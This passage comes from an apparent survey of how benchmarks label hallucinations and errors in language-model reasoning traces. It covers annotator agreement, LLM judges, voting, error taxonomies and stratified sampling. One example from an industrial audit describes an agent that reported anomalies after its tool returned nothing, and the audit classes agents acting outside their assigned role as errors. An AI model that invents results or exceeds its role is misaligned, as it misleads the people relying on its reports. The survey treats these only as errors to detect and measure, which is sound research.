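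Fleiss's kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. AuthenHallu's kappa of 0.591 measures agreement on whether an answer contains a hallucination. If about 31% of answers in the first half contained hallucinations, as in the whole set, then any two annotators agreed on roughly 82% of answers, and the lead annotator had to settle about a quarter of them. The labels therefore depend heavily on one person's judgment in the first half and entirely on one person's judgment in the second.

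These are conversational answers averaging 134 tokens, not reasoning traces. Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as a hallucination. The annotators had to count an answer as hallucinated if it conflicted with the user's request, even if everything in it was true. In one example, a user asks how to make a drug and the model describes the drug instead.

There is less evidence on human agreement for long traces. He et al. gave some traces to more than one team to compute a consistency rate, but they don't report it. Pandit et al. describe three rounds of agreement checks and also give no figure. The most informative figure still comes from ProcessBench, whose builders discarded about 30% of solutions because too few experts agreed.

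### What long traces do to accuracy

A long trace gives a labeller more chances to lose track of the reasoning. The builders of these datasets did not report how length affects human labellers, but He et al. measured its effect on LLM judges from 2024 and early 2025. The judges' average F1 was markedly lower on traces of 4,000–7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000–3,000. Process reward models, which score one section at a time, varied less with length but were less accurate overall. Long traces tend to come from hard problems, so length may not be the only cause of the judges' decline.

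*Reasoning Denoiser* tests this more directly by comparing detectors on the same traces before and after removing irrelevant and repetitive steps. Removing them improved detection of wrong final answers. This result may not fully carry over to labelling each step, but DeltaBench's annotators judged 27% of the reasoning they read to be redundant, so there is a lot of unnecessary text that could distract a labeller.

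A longer solution also gives a judge more chances to reject a correct step. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 wrongly rejected 5.65% of correct steps, and it rejected at least one step in 6 of the 42 fully correct solutions (14%). If its mistakes were independent, it would reject at least one step in about 41% of fully correct nine-step solutions, so the mistakes must cluster in certain solutions. Hard2Verify's strict rule on inherited errors probably contributes to the clustering, because a judge that wrongly rejects one step will then reject the steps that use it.

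### Judges with and without web search

Labelling with a model judge alone takes the least human work. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) asked ten small models about recurring events held in 2020 and 2022, and collected 150 responses to each question from each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled all 300,000 responses as genuine, hallucinated or unknown, using "unknown" when the model answered that it did not know. A person would have needed 5,000 hours to label them at one minute per response. The responses are factual answers, not reasoning traces.

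Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used Claude Sonnet 4 with web search to judge answers to LongFact++, a large set of prompts that ask for long, detailed factual answers. The model picked out entities such as names, dates and citations, searched for evidence, and labelled each entity as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. Obeso and colleagues counted the last two labels as hallucinations, whereas Liu and colleagues' definition would exclude entities that nobody can check.

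Web search would correct a judge that gets the date of Sputnik 1 wrong. It would help much less with checking a step in a new proof, because no web page is likely to discuss that step. Searching also adds cost.

To see what their judge missed, Obeso and colleagues had a language model reword passages from Wikipedia and insert 904 factual errors. The judge found 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. It gave the right label whenever it checked a passage containing an inserted error, and the 175 errors it missed were all in passages it never picked out for checking. Listing every entity in a separate pass before judging each one might therefore help more than a better search tool. Obeso and colleagues warn that Wikipedia facts are probably easier to verify than the hallucinations models produce naturally.

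How a judge is prompted can also change its labels. Pandit and colleagues asked judges to name the first faulty step directly, then asked them to judge every step and worked out the first error from those verdicts. Judging every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for finding the first error from 52.5 to 62.8, but lowered that of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, from 45.2 to 33.6. The solutions and human labels were the same in both cases, so a builder planning to use a judge should first try several prompts on human-labelled traces.

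### When the judge makes the same mistake

The main danger of using a model to label another model's reasoning is circularity, because the judge and the detector being tested may share the same errors. Suppose an LLM judge has also learned that Sputnik 1 flew in 1958. It will reject the first step of trace A, which is right, and accept the first step of trace B, which is wrong. A detector closely related to the judge may well make the same mistake, match the labels and get a perfect score.

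A judge may miss an error in a proof because it cannot solve the problem itself. Hard2Verify can be used to measure this because people labelled every step. The table shows how closely six judges matched those labels.

| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Faulty steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% |
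| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 96.8% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% |

The weaker judges accept nearly every step. GPT-4.1 agrees with the annotators on 63% of steps, compared with 58% for a judge that accepts every step. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct catches fewer than one in six faulty steps. Zhang and colleagues used the same model as the judge for their training labels. It probably did better on their problems, but a benchmark builder cannot assume that it will do well on olympiad proofs.

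Pandit and colleagues observe that the judges' ranking roughly matches their ability to solve very hard problems, and suggest that some of that ability may be necessary for checking solutions. When they read Seed-OSS-36B's verdicts, they found that it often accepted claims with too little support. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro had proved an equality at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. An annotator caught the error, but Seed-OSS-36B passed the step without mentioning it.

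Pandit and colleagues are more optimistic about the strongest models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each graded their own solutions, and the share of steps a model graded correctly was usually higher than the share it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues infer that checking tends to be easier than solving, so a judge may not need to be as capable as the model it checks. However, a judge can match the share of correct steps without checking anything. If 60% of the steps in a solution are correct, a judge that accepts every step grades 60% of them correctly, so a higher figure shows only that the judge does better than accepting everything.

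It is also unclear whether models are worse at spotting their own mistakes than those of other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of faulty steps when judging its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's mistakes may be harder to spot. He et al. found that DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models. But DeepSeek-R1 makes few calculation errors, which most judges find easiest to recognise, so its traces may be hard for every judge. A fair test would compare several judges on the same traces and check whether each judge's score drops further than the others' on traces it wrote itself.

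Models from 2026 still make mistakes on difficult material, as GPT-5.4 did on MedPRMBench and Gemini 3.1 did on Chi and Wang's logic traces. Both tests use injected errors, though, and the newest models may well do better than GPT-5 on natural errors in olympiad proofs. GPT-5.4 also rejected about a quarter of the correct steps in the medical traces, so a benchmark builder can't assume that a judge's mistakes are always too lenient.

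### Why voting may not help

Builders often hope to improve labels by taking a majority vote among judges. Let $\theta$ be the chance that one judge catches a given error. If three judges make independent mistakes, the chance that at least two of them catch it is

$$P_{\text{majority}} = 3\theta^2 - 2\theta^3$$

The vote would catch 89% of errors if $\theta = 0.79$, about GPT-5's rate on Hard2Verify. If $\theta = 0.44$, about Claude Sonnet 4's rate, it would catch only 41%, fewer than the 44% one judge would catch alone. Voting among judges that miss most errors makes the labels more lenient, even if the judges' mistakes are independent.

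Voting doesn't help strong judges either if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose every judge catches the same 80% of errors and misses the other 20%. A vote among them also catches 80%, however many judges take part. If each judge still caught 80% but their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of three would catch about 90%.

Pandit and colleagues tested majority voting over repeated verdicts from one model, gpt-oss-20B, at its lowest reasoning setting. Voting over 4 to 16 verdicts did not meaningfully improve on a single verdict, but letting the model reason for longer raised its score on individual steps from 59.7 to 70.9. They suggest that a judge has to work through the steps in order, and that combining rushed verdicts cannot substitute for this. Voting may also have failed for a simpler reason, which is that the model repeats its own mistakes.

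On AuthenHallu, Ren and colleagues combined the verdicts of three or five models and got F1 scores between 58.9 and 62.7, below the 63.9 of the best single model, Qwen-3-32B. They conclude that the models tend to make the same mistakes. That may be right, but a vote also gives weak models the same weight as strong ones. Three of the models in the five-model vote had F1 scores of about 51, which could lower the combined score even if their mistakes were unrelated. Counting how often the models missed the same hallucinations would separate the two explanations.

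Builders can still use disagreement between judges to decide which traces people should read first. They should also have people read a random sample of the traces on which the judges agreed, because disagreement won't reveal a mistake that every judge makes.

### What a validation figure covers

Benchmark builders who use a judge usually report how often people agreed with it. Obeso and colleagues had a human annotator search the web and label 50 randomly chosen entities. The annotator's labels matched the judge's for 42 of them (84%). The 95% confidence interval for agreement runs from about 71% to 92%, so people might dispute about 8% to 29% of the judge's labels.

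The check also covers only the entities that the judge had picked out, so any hallucination the judge had overlooked could not appear in the sample. Overlooking passages was also how the judge missed the inserted errors. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this limit of the check, which is why they also ran the test with inserted errors.

Ricco and colleagues checked 1,000 responses and found that 87.9% of Claude's labels matched the human ones. The larger sample narrows the interval to about 86% to 90%. Two doctoral students in computer science each labelled 400 of the responses alone, and both labelled the other 200. A senior researcher settled their disagreements. The students agreed on 94% of the responses they both labelled, with a kappa of 0.86, so Claude differed from the final human labels about twice as often as the students differed from each other. If the sample is representative,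 human labellers would disagree with around 28,000 of the 231,473 labels that Ricco and colleagues kept for their analysis.

Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence. Obeso and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 relabel 224 answers and found that one detector's AUC rose slightly, from 0.910 to 0.923. They take this as a sign that the choice of judge has little effect on the labels. But both judges are Claude models and could make the same mistakes. Two sets of labels can also give similar AUCs while disagreeing about many individual items.

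A validation figure also depends on what the reviewers were shown. The annotator who checked the 50 entities did not see the judge's labels. Reviewers who see a verdict first may be anchored by it and accept a label they would not have chosen alone. The experts who reviewed the labels of Lu, Pan and colleagues agreed with more than 96% of them, and PRMBench's volunteers approved over 92% of the edits they read. Both rates are higher than the earlier 84% and 87.9%. Anchoring could be part of the reason, but the tasks differ too much to be sure. A benchmark builder could test for anchoring by hiding the verdict from half of the reviewers and comparing the two groups' agreement rates.

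### Choosing between people and judges

Human labels are less reliable than they may seem. ProcessBench's experts hesitated over problems they could not solve, and AuthenHallu's annotators probably disagreed about nearly one answer in five. On the hardest proofs, a current model may judge steps more accurately than the annotator, and the benchmark would then count the model's valid objections as mistakes. GPT-5 rejected 61 steps that Hard2Verify's annotators had accepted. After so much human review, most of these rejections are probably GPT-5's mistakes, but some of the steps could be ones the annotators wrongly accepted. A model judge can also read every step of every trace, cheaply enough for a builder to relabel everything when the definition of hallucination changes.

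When several people label a trace separately, their mistakes partly cancel out, but a model judge that accepts poorly supported steps will accept them throughout the benchmark. A detector that flags those steps will then be scored as wrong. This seems a more serious fault in a test set than inconsistency among human annotators, because collecting more labels from the same judge will not reduce it.

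Most builders of step-level test sets have used human labellers. Pandit and colleagues compare six such sets, including their own. Five of the six contain natural errors, and people labelled all five. The next table covers a wider range of datasets, including the two labelled by Claude.

| Dataset | Reference available | Label source | Builders' stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | Answer and worked solution | People | Annotators were slower and less accurate without the solutions |
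| ReTruthQA | Answer | Rollouts, then an LLM judge, then people | Each filter removes traces that do not fit the definition |
| DeltaBench | Solutions or test cases, which settle only the outcome | People, after automatic screening | Qualified annotators for quality; screening to save their time |
| Hard2Verify | One official solution among several possible | People, with tools | A proof needs a rigorous check of every step |
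| AuthenHallu | None | People | Automated labels could add noise or bias |
| LongFact++ answers | None, but the judge can search the web | LLM judge with search | Labels needed at scale and tied to exact words |
| Answers about recurring events | None | LLM judge alone | Scale, at a fraction of the cost of people |

A dataset's size and purpose are better guides to who labelled it than whether it has reference answers, since people labelled sets with and without them. People labelled test sets of at most a few thousand items. Model judges labelled hundreds of thousands of answers for a statistical analysis, and thousands of long answers used mainly to train detectors.

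Seven datasets are too few to establish a general pattern, but they support a workable rule. People should label the whole test set if the builder can afford it. A judge can label a larger set if it both catches the faulty steps and accepts the sound ones in a random sample of the same kind of trace, which people have labelled without seeing its verdicts. GPT-5 would not qualify on olympiad proofs because it misses a fifth of the faulty steps, but it could still flag steps for people to recheck.

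## Sorting errors into types

A detector that catches 70% of faulty traces might catch nearly all the wrong sums and few of the false dates, or the reverse. If the labels are only "faulty" and "sound", nobody can tell which. As Belikova and Rykov point out, such labels make a contradiction, an unsupported addition and an invalid inference look the same. If each error has a type label, researchers can measure the detector's sensitivity to each type. They can't split the false-alarm rate by type unless the detector also predicts error types, because a sound trace has no error to classify.

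Builders can also use the types as sampling groups, drawing a set number of errors from each. This works only if two annotators would put the same error in the same group, every error has a group, and there is a rule for traces with several errors.

Clear boundaries between error types are hard to draw. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, requires its subtypes to be distinguishable, similarly fine-grained and concrete enough for annotators to apply. Yet it puts "Year Discrepancy" under Number while also having a Temporal category, so an annotator could reasonably classify trace B's wrong date under either.

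A pilot can reveal errors that fit none of the planned types. *ZINA* (2025), a study of errors in image captions, planned five types, tried them on 200 samples, and added a sixth after annotators kept finding wrong numbers. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of answers to questions about documents, coded errors that fitted no existing type as "miscellaneous" and later derived new types from them. A miscellaneous group allows every error to be classified, but a detector's score on it is hard to interpret because the errors in it may have nothing in common.

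### One error under three schemes

Some schemes sort errors by what they violate. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses five types: contradicting a known fact, fabricating a fact, departing from the supplied context, contradicting oneself and disobeying an instruction. FG-PRM uses similar types.

Another way to sort errors is by whether they lie in a premise or in the inference drawn from it. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) do this in *PHANTOM RECALL* for logic puzzles they altered so that the well-known solution no longer works.

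A scheme can also sort errors by the stage of the task where they occur. *AgentHallu* (2026) covers AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. Its main categories are planning, retrieval, reasoning, human interaction and tool use.

The table applies all three to trace B, which dates Sputnik 1 to 1958 and concludes that the gap was 11 years. The entries are inferred from the definitions.

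| Scheme | Step 1: "1958" | Step 3: 1969 − 1958 = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| What the error violates | Factual contradiction | Factual contradiction if the step asserts an 11-year gap, but no logical inconsistency |
| Premise or inference | Unsupported assumption | Error carried forward into the premise |
| Task stage | Reasoning, or retrieval if the model misread a page it had looked up | Reasoning, or tool use if a calculator call went wrong |

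The wrong date is a factual error, a premise error or a reasoning error, depending on the scheme. Its category can also change within a scheme. If the question came with an encyclopedia page that gave 1957, the date would contradict the supplied context as well as the facts.

The term "reasoning" is especially inconsistent across benchmarks. Trace B contains no faulty logic, but its error would probably still count as a reasoning hallucination in a scheme based on task stages. A survey, *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), uses the same term for plausible but flawed plans, which *AgentHallu* puts in a separate planning category. Scores for "reasoning errors" from two benchmarks may therefore measure different abilities.

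### Premises and conclusions in Phantom Recall

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues treat each sentence of a trace as a step and split it into a premise and a conclusion. They then put the step in one of five categories.

| Category | Premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Logically sound step | Right | Right |
| Deductive failure | Right | Wrong |
| Compounded failure | Wrong | Wrong |
| Fortuitous correctness | Wrong | Right |
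| Declarative statement | Restates a clue or earlier finding | None |

This scheme separates cases that others combine. Step 3 of trace C, which subtracts one wrong date from another and gets 12, is a case of fortuitous correctness. A trace that gives both dates correctly but concludes 11 contains a deductive failure.

Step 3 of trace B is less clear. Under the guidelines for human annotators, it is a compounded failure because a wrong premise leads to a wrong conclusion. But the prompt for the automatic GPT-4o version tells the model to assume the premise is true and check whether the conclusion follows. It does follow, so the model should mark the conclusion as right and the step as fortuitously correct. The prompt also includes a code for conclusions that are wrong because of a flawed premise, which conflicts with that instruction.

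Three people labelled the traces, and each pair agreed on 89% to 93% of labels. GPT-4o matched the people 71% of the time. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because about half of all steps were sound. If the percentages refer to the five main categories, kappa, which corrects for chance, would be roughly 0.87 between people and 0.58 between GPT-4o and people. People can evidently apply the scheme consistently, at least to puzzles. The conflicting instructions may explain part of GPT-4o's lower agreement.

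The scheme would need changes for questions that depend on outside knowledge. GPT-4o checks each premise only against the puzzle and earlier steps, which makes sense when the puzzle contains everything needed to solve it. Under that rule, even the correct date in trace A would count as an unsupported assumption, because the question doesn't mention 1957.

### Agreement by type in industrial workflows

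*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) audits 225 runs by AI agents on simulated industrial tasks, such as checking a chiller's sensor data for anomalies. Each run contains tool calls and the tools' output as well as written reasoning. An LLM judge and a human reviewer labelled each run with any of five error types.

| Type | Meaning | Runs marked by the reviewer | Of these, also marked by the judge | Raw agreement | Kappa |
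|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 49 | 33 | 89% | 0.656 |
| Procedural | An agent skips, reorders or invents a required step | 95 | 78 | 81% | 0.613 |
| Factual | A claim contradicts the data | 65 | 50 | 83% | 0.595 |
| Logical | A conclusion does not follow from its premises | 21 | 4 | 90% | 0.211 |
| Referential | A step relies on an entity or result absent from the run so far | 17 | 3 | 91% | 0.176 |

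Badave and colleagues call the agreement moderate to substantial for the first three types and slight for the other two. They attribute the low figures to real ambiguity, arguing that two qualified reviewers could disagree about the same run. But these kappas measure agreement between a judge and one reviewer per run, so they can't show whether two people would agree. The judge missed 17 of the 21 logical errors and may be bad at finding them.

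The two low kappas also depend on very few cases. If the judge had caught four more of the 17 referential errors, the kappa for that type would have been 0.41. Raw agreement is highest for the two rare types because both raters usually marked them absent.

The reviewers may not have worked independently of the judge. Badave and colleagues describe the human review as blind, but each reviewer's PDF included the judge's verdict, with the predicted type and location, and an instruction to ignore it at first. If reviewers looked anyway, agreement would be too high for every type.

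The judge's prompt also defined some types differently from the paper. In the paper, a scope error means that an agent acts outside its role, while in the prompt it means answering a different question. Scope has the highest kappa, which is surprising given such different definitions. The reviewers may have used the prompt's definition, or the verdicts may have influenced them.

Badave and colleagues suggest that agreement is high for errors a rater can spot from local evidence and low for errors that require comparing several steps. This conflicts with their description of the error types, in which procedural and scope errors need the most context. A better test would have two people label each run without seeing the judge's verdict.

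### Twelve types in HalluScope

*HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of model answers to questions about images. Gemini-3-Pro inserted errors into correct answers and marked the errors in incorrect ones, assigning each faulty span of text one of 12 types. Three annotators then checked the same 100 items from the test set, judging whether the spans and types were right.

Two annotators each accepted 80% of the items, and the third accepted 76%. At least two of the three accepted 86%, which Jin and colleagues take as evidence of high quality. They report that annotators mostly disagreed about the type of hallucination, not about whether a span was hallucinated. For example, annotators sometimes differed over whether a wrong number was a misread quantity or a calculation error.

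The 86% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a majority would have accepted about 88% of items even if each annotator had accepted items at random at their usual rate. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 66% to 76% of items, for kappas of 0.25, 0.24 and 0.01. They therefore rejected roughly similar numbers of items, but agreed on which ones had a bad label little more than they would have by chance. However, a test item contains 4.6 hallucinated spans on average, so an annotator could have rejected an item over a single disputed type when its other labels were fine.

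HalluScope provides limited evidence about text because half of its types concern perception, such as misidentifying an object or its colour. Logical errors, calculation errors, knowledge errors and misunderstood questions apply directly to written reasoning, but Jin and colleagues give no separate agreement figures for them. An annotator of text could still have to choose between a misread number and a calculation error, for instance when a model copies a figure wrongly in the middle of a sum.

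*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), which also uses images, reports a similar difficulty. Its agreement score for hallucinated spans was 0.42 when types were ignored and 0.31 when they had to match. It is still unclear whether types reduce agreement this much in text-only reasoning, but the puzzle results suggest that a small, well-defined set of types can produce higher agreement.

### When one trace needs several labels

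Suppose a model dates Sputnik 1 to 1958, gives the right year for the Moon landing, and then writes 1969 − 1958 = 10. The trace contains a factual error and a calculation error, and each lowers the answer by one year.

*Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) has a model assign each wrong response a single type, based on the most critical mistake that led to the wrong answer. This rule doesn't determine the type when a response has a wrong date followed by a bad subtraction and neither mistake is more critical. Labelling only the first error would record the wrong date but leave out the subtraction. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a set of Arabic answers to factual questions, attaches types to spans of text, so one response can have several.

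Using single labels can lose a lot of information. In the industrial audit, 75 of the 154 hallucinated runs had more than one type. The reviewers assigned 247 types in total, and a limit of one per run would have discarded 93 of them.

Some of these runs contain separate errors, but in others a single statement fits two types. In one run, the anomaly-detection tool returned nothing, but the agent that wrote the summary still reported anomalies. Badave and colleagues count this as both procedural and factual, because the agent claimed to have completed a step that had failed and also invented its result. Readers can tell such overlaps from separate errors only if the types are attached to spans instead of whole runs.

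An inherited error should not count as a new type. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing reasoning traces, separates core errors from the inherited errors that follow from them. About 44% of the tool's false alarms were statements it wrongly labelled as inherited errors, often because it had wrongly flagged an early statement and then the later ones that depended on it. If inherited errors had their own sampling group, many of the group's examples could come from one early mistake.

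A practical compromise is to record every error type in a trace but assign the trace to a sampling group based on the type of its first error. Each trace then belongs to exactly one group, but types that tend to appear after another error will be under-represented.

### A separate question for each type

Liu, Xue and colleagues used a separate yes-or-no task for each type of error, so they didn't have to choose a single type. They tested decision models, which choose from a fixed list of verdicts and give each verdict a probability instead of writing an explanation. The five tasks contain 9,852 items from six existing datasets.

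Trace B would be a "yes" in the task on factual contradictions and a "no" in the task on logical inconsistency, because it never contradicts itself. A "no" means only that the target error is absent, so the item may still contain other errors. If a detector built to flag any error flagged such an item, the flag would be counted as a false alarm even though the item is faulty.

In the two factual tasks, by contrast, the "no" items contain no factual errors of either kind. Many responses also contain both types, including 115 of the 307 responses with a factual error in FAVABench, one of the source datasets. The tasks therefore test whether a detector finds each type, but a detector that couldn't tell a contradiction from a fabrication could still score well on both.

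The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing scores 50. The general-purpose model is OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, and the other two are decision models.

| Type | gpt-6-sol | Perplexity's pplx | OpenAI's gpt-6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | 82 | 79 | 78 |
| Factual fabrication | 82 | 80 | 83 |
| Conflict with context | 83 | 83 | 64 |
| Logical inconsistency | 77 | 73 | 67 |
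| Disobeyed instruction | 79 | 71 | 54 |

gpt-6-luna had the highest score on fabrications but did little better than guessing on instructions, a difference that a single overall score would hide. However, the tasks draw on different datasets, which may partly explain the gaps between error types. On one dataset, all six judges in the study scored 12 to 18 points higher on fabrications than on contradictions, but on FAVABench there was no consistent gap.

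Only one of the six datasets, ROSCOE, contains step-by-step reasoning. It supplies 755 items for the logic task, and 89 of them contain a contradiction. The rest of that task consists of news, encyclopedia and story texts, many with inserted contradictions. gpt-6-sol scored 78 on those texts but only 65 on the reasoning chains, where it missed 63% of the contradictions. Its score of 77 for logical inconsistency therefore overstates how well it checks reasoning.

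### Fine types or coarse ones

One objection to fine types is that they depend too much on who draws up the list. DeltaBench has 23 types, HalluTruthQA-4K has 22, and *Reasoning Jury* (2026) has 56. To build the list of 56, a language model read errors in batches and added a type whenever an error fitted none of the existing ones. It could not revise existing types, so reading the same errors in a different order might have produced a different list. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), which studies models predicting what a program will do, had people group similar failures and discuss the groups until they agreed. Another team might have grouped them differently.

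An arbitrary boundary between error types can change a finding. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues count "insufficient evidence" as a premise error, although they define it as a correct premise that does not support the conclusion. It is the most common of their premise errors, at 24% to 27%. If they had classed it as a faulty inference, which seems to fit the definition better, they would have attributed fewer errors to bad premises.

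A set of error types can be useful even if other sets are possible, provided that annotators apply it consistently and different types need different fixes. In the industrial audit, one model had scope errors in 18 of its 27 hallucinated runs, while another had them in 2 of 22. A developer working on the first model would have good reason to look first at how the agents divide their roles.

The evidence that type labels help models correct themselves is more modest. Jin and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B feedback on its answers over four rounds. Its accuracy rose from 68.8% to 77.6% when the feedback marked the faulty spans, and to 79.4% when it also named their types. The additional gain from naming the types was about 13 answers out of 733. Adding explanations brought accuracy to 81.2%. On a second benchmark, naming the types did not improve this model's accuracy further. The types came from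 a diagnostic model that often got them wrong, so more accurate labels might help more.

Merging two error types makes sense when annotators often confuse them and the same fix would work for both, or when one type is too rare to give a meaningful score. HalluScope's test set, for example, has only 7 misunderstood questions among its 3,375 spans. A wrong date and a wrong subtraction should stay separate even if both are rare, because they need different fixes.

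Merging error types makes it harder to tell whether a finding applies to each one. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) combines RAGTruth's four types of hallucination in retrieval-based answers and acknowledges that its findings may not hold for each type. Labelling errors by specific type and merging the types during analysis is therefore safer.

Merging error types can raise agreement without improving the labels. In 13 runs of the industrial audit, the reviewer marked a referential error and the judge also flagged some hallucination, but in 10 of those runs the judge labelled only other types. If the judge flagged the same errors but labelled them factual, merging the two types would remove a difference in naming. If it flagged different errors, merging would raise the agreement figure even though the judge missed the referential ones. Comparing the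 marked spans would show which happened.

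## Balancing error types by stratified sampling

Once every error has a type, a builder can decide how many of each type to include. Otherwise, the mix depends on which errors the models made when writing the traces, and a rare type may have too few examples to give a useful score. The rarest type in the test set of Jin and colleagues has seven spans, so detecting one more span raises a detector's recall on that type by 14 percentage points. The usual remedy is stratified sampling, in which the builder divides the items into groups and draws a set number from each.

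A benchmark that uses stratified sampling doesn't necessarily have equal numbers of each type. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) presents detectors that predict whether a model will hallucinate about an image before it begins to answer. It used stratified sampling to keep natural proportions, splitting 10,000 questions into training and validation sets with the same mix of types.

### What a builder can balance

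Some builders balance faulty traces against sound ones. In one of ReTruthQA's tests, each question comes with one hallucinated trace and one truthful trace. Balancing right and wrong answers does not guarantee an even split of faulty and sound traces. Half of ProcessBench's solutions have right answers, but 521 of those contain an error, so about 65% of the set is faulty.

Other builders balance the skills that their questions test. In *Seeing Clearly without Training*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present RSHBench, a set of 371 questions about satellite and aerial images, which they use to measure how often models hallucinate, not to score detectors. They set quotas for skills such as recognising colours, counting, judging distance and reasoning in several steps, so that none would dominate.

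These quotas balanced the questions but not the errors. Three LLM judges classified the hallucinations in each model's reasoning and answers. Of GPT-4o's 371 responses, about 112 misidentified an object and 72 contained invalid reasoning, but only one made an unjustified causal claim and only one contradicted itself. These responses would therefore barely test a detector on the last two types.

Balancing error types is easy when the errors are injected, as in PRMBench. When the errors occur naturally, the builder has to find and classify them first.

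### Classifying first, then sampling

To balance natural errors, the builder first collects a large pool of traces, finds the faulty ones and gives each a provisional type, usually with an LLM. The builder then draws a set number from each provisional group, and people check the labels of those traces.

The first stage has to be large. Suppose one trace in five is faulty and one error in 20 is logical. To get 200 logical errors, the builder needs about 4,000 faulty traces, or about 20,000 traces in all. At about $15 a trace, as in DeltaBench, human labels for the whole pool would cost $300,000. If an LLM does the first stage and people read only 200 traces from each of three groups, the human labels cost $9,000.

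*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) used this design to check LLM judges that rated models' descriptions of their own behaviour. For one judge, people rated 97 responses. The quota was 20 per method for responses the judge had classed as hallucinated, but as low as 3 for some minor categories. A simple average of the 97 ratings would give rare categories too much weight, so the study reweighted the categories to correct for the quotas before estimating how often the models hallucinated.

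The grouping also determines which scores remain valid without weights. Sampling by the category a judge predicted distorts the judge's recall but doesn't affect its precision within each category. If the builder samples by true error type instead, a detector's recall on each type stays valid, but its precision is distorted.

### How equal groups can reverse a ranking

Suppose 70% of a model's natural errors are arithmetic, 25% are factual and 5% are logical. Two detectors catch the shares below. All the numbers are invented.

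| Error type | Natural share | Detector A catches | Detector B catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Factual | 25% | 60% | 70% |
| Logical | 5% | 20% | 70% |
| **Recall on the natural mix** | | **79%** | **70%** |
| **Recall with equal groups** | | **57%** | **70%** |

Detector A's recall on the natural mix is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.79. With equal groups, its recall is the average of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.20, which is about 0.57. A has higher recall than B on the natural mix but lower recall with equal groups, even though neither detector has changed.

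The natural figure is the share of this model's errors that the detector would catch in use. The equal-group figure is the detector's average performance across error types, which is more useful for finding error types it often misses. A developer who wanted to catch as many errors as possible would choose A, and one who couldn't accept missing most of the logical errors would choose B.

Equal groups are not neutral, because they give a logical error 14 times the weight of an arithmetic one, relative to their natural frequencies. The result also depends on how finely the builder divides the types. If the builder split arithmetic errors into addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and A caught 90% of each, A's average over the six types would be 73%, and A would be ahead again. Publishing the recall for each type avoids the problem, because readers can then apply their own weights.

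An error type's natural share doesn't measure its importance either. *TopoBench* (2026), which tests models on hard topological puzzles, compared how often each type of error appeared with how much it contributed to failure, as measured by intervention. Neither an error's frequency nor its correlation with failure reliably predicted its causal effect. Giving up and going round in circles had the strongest correlations with failure, but they mostly happened after the reasoning had gone wrong. A benchmark builder who wants scores to reflect harm has to weight error types by the harm they do.

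Changing the weights of error types can reverse a ranking of two detectors by recall only if each detector is better on at least one type. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where one detector is better on all of them. The study tested detectors on 6,292 attempts by models to turn word problems into optimization models, which consist of formulas and solver code. It reports both an equal-weight score and one that reflects natural frequencies. These attempts are not reasoning traces, but a benchmark of written reasoning that reports both scores is hard to find.

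| F1 on natural errors | Number of cases | One-agent detector | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective (what to maximise or minimise) | 92 | 0.404 | 0.541 |
| Variables | 1,126 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Constraints | 571 | 0.504 | 0.579 |
| Implementation in code | 675 | 0.294 | 0.431 |
| Equal weight for each category | | 0.382 | 0.512 |
| Natural frequencies | | 0.379 | 0.486 |

OptArgus, which divides the work among specialised agents, is ahead in every row. Its lead falls from 13 points when error types are weighted equally to 11 when they are weighted by their natural frequency.

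### Whose natural mix?

The 70% share for arithmetic errors in the example may be too high for some models. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 1,068 failed attempts at maths problems and found a locatable false equation in only 32.9% of them. In the rest, every equation was true. One trace's only mistake was to multiply 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, a step the problem didn't call for. If detector A caught 90% of the false equations and 20% of the other failures, its recall on this mix would be 43%, lower than B's even without equal groups.

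*AudioProcessBench* (2026) contains 3,872 traces in which six models reason about sound recordings. Its builders chose not to balance error types, because the imbalance reflects how the models fail and equal numbers of each type would make the benchmark less representative. That is a good reason if the benchmark is meant to represent those six models, but the mix of errors differed between them, so another model could have a different mix.

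In *AudioProcessBench*, early steps mostly contain errors about which sounds are present and what they are like, while later steps contain more reasoning errors. Sampling more reasoning errors to balance the types would therefore make the average error come later in the trace. A detector that is weak on late steps would then score lower, and could be mistaken for one that is weak on reasoning.

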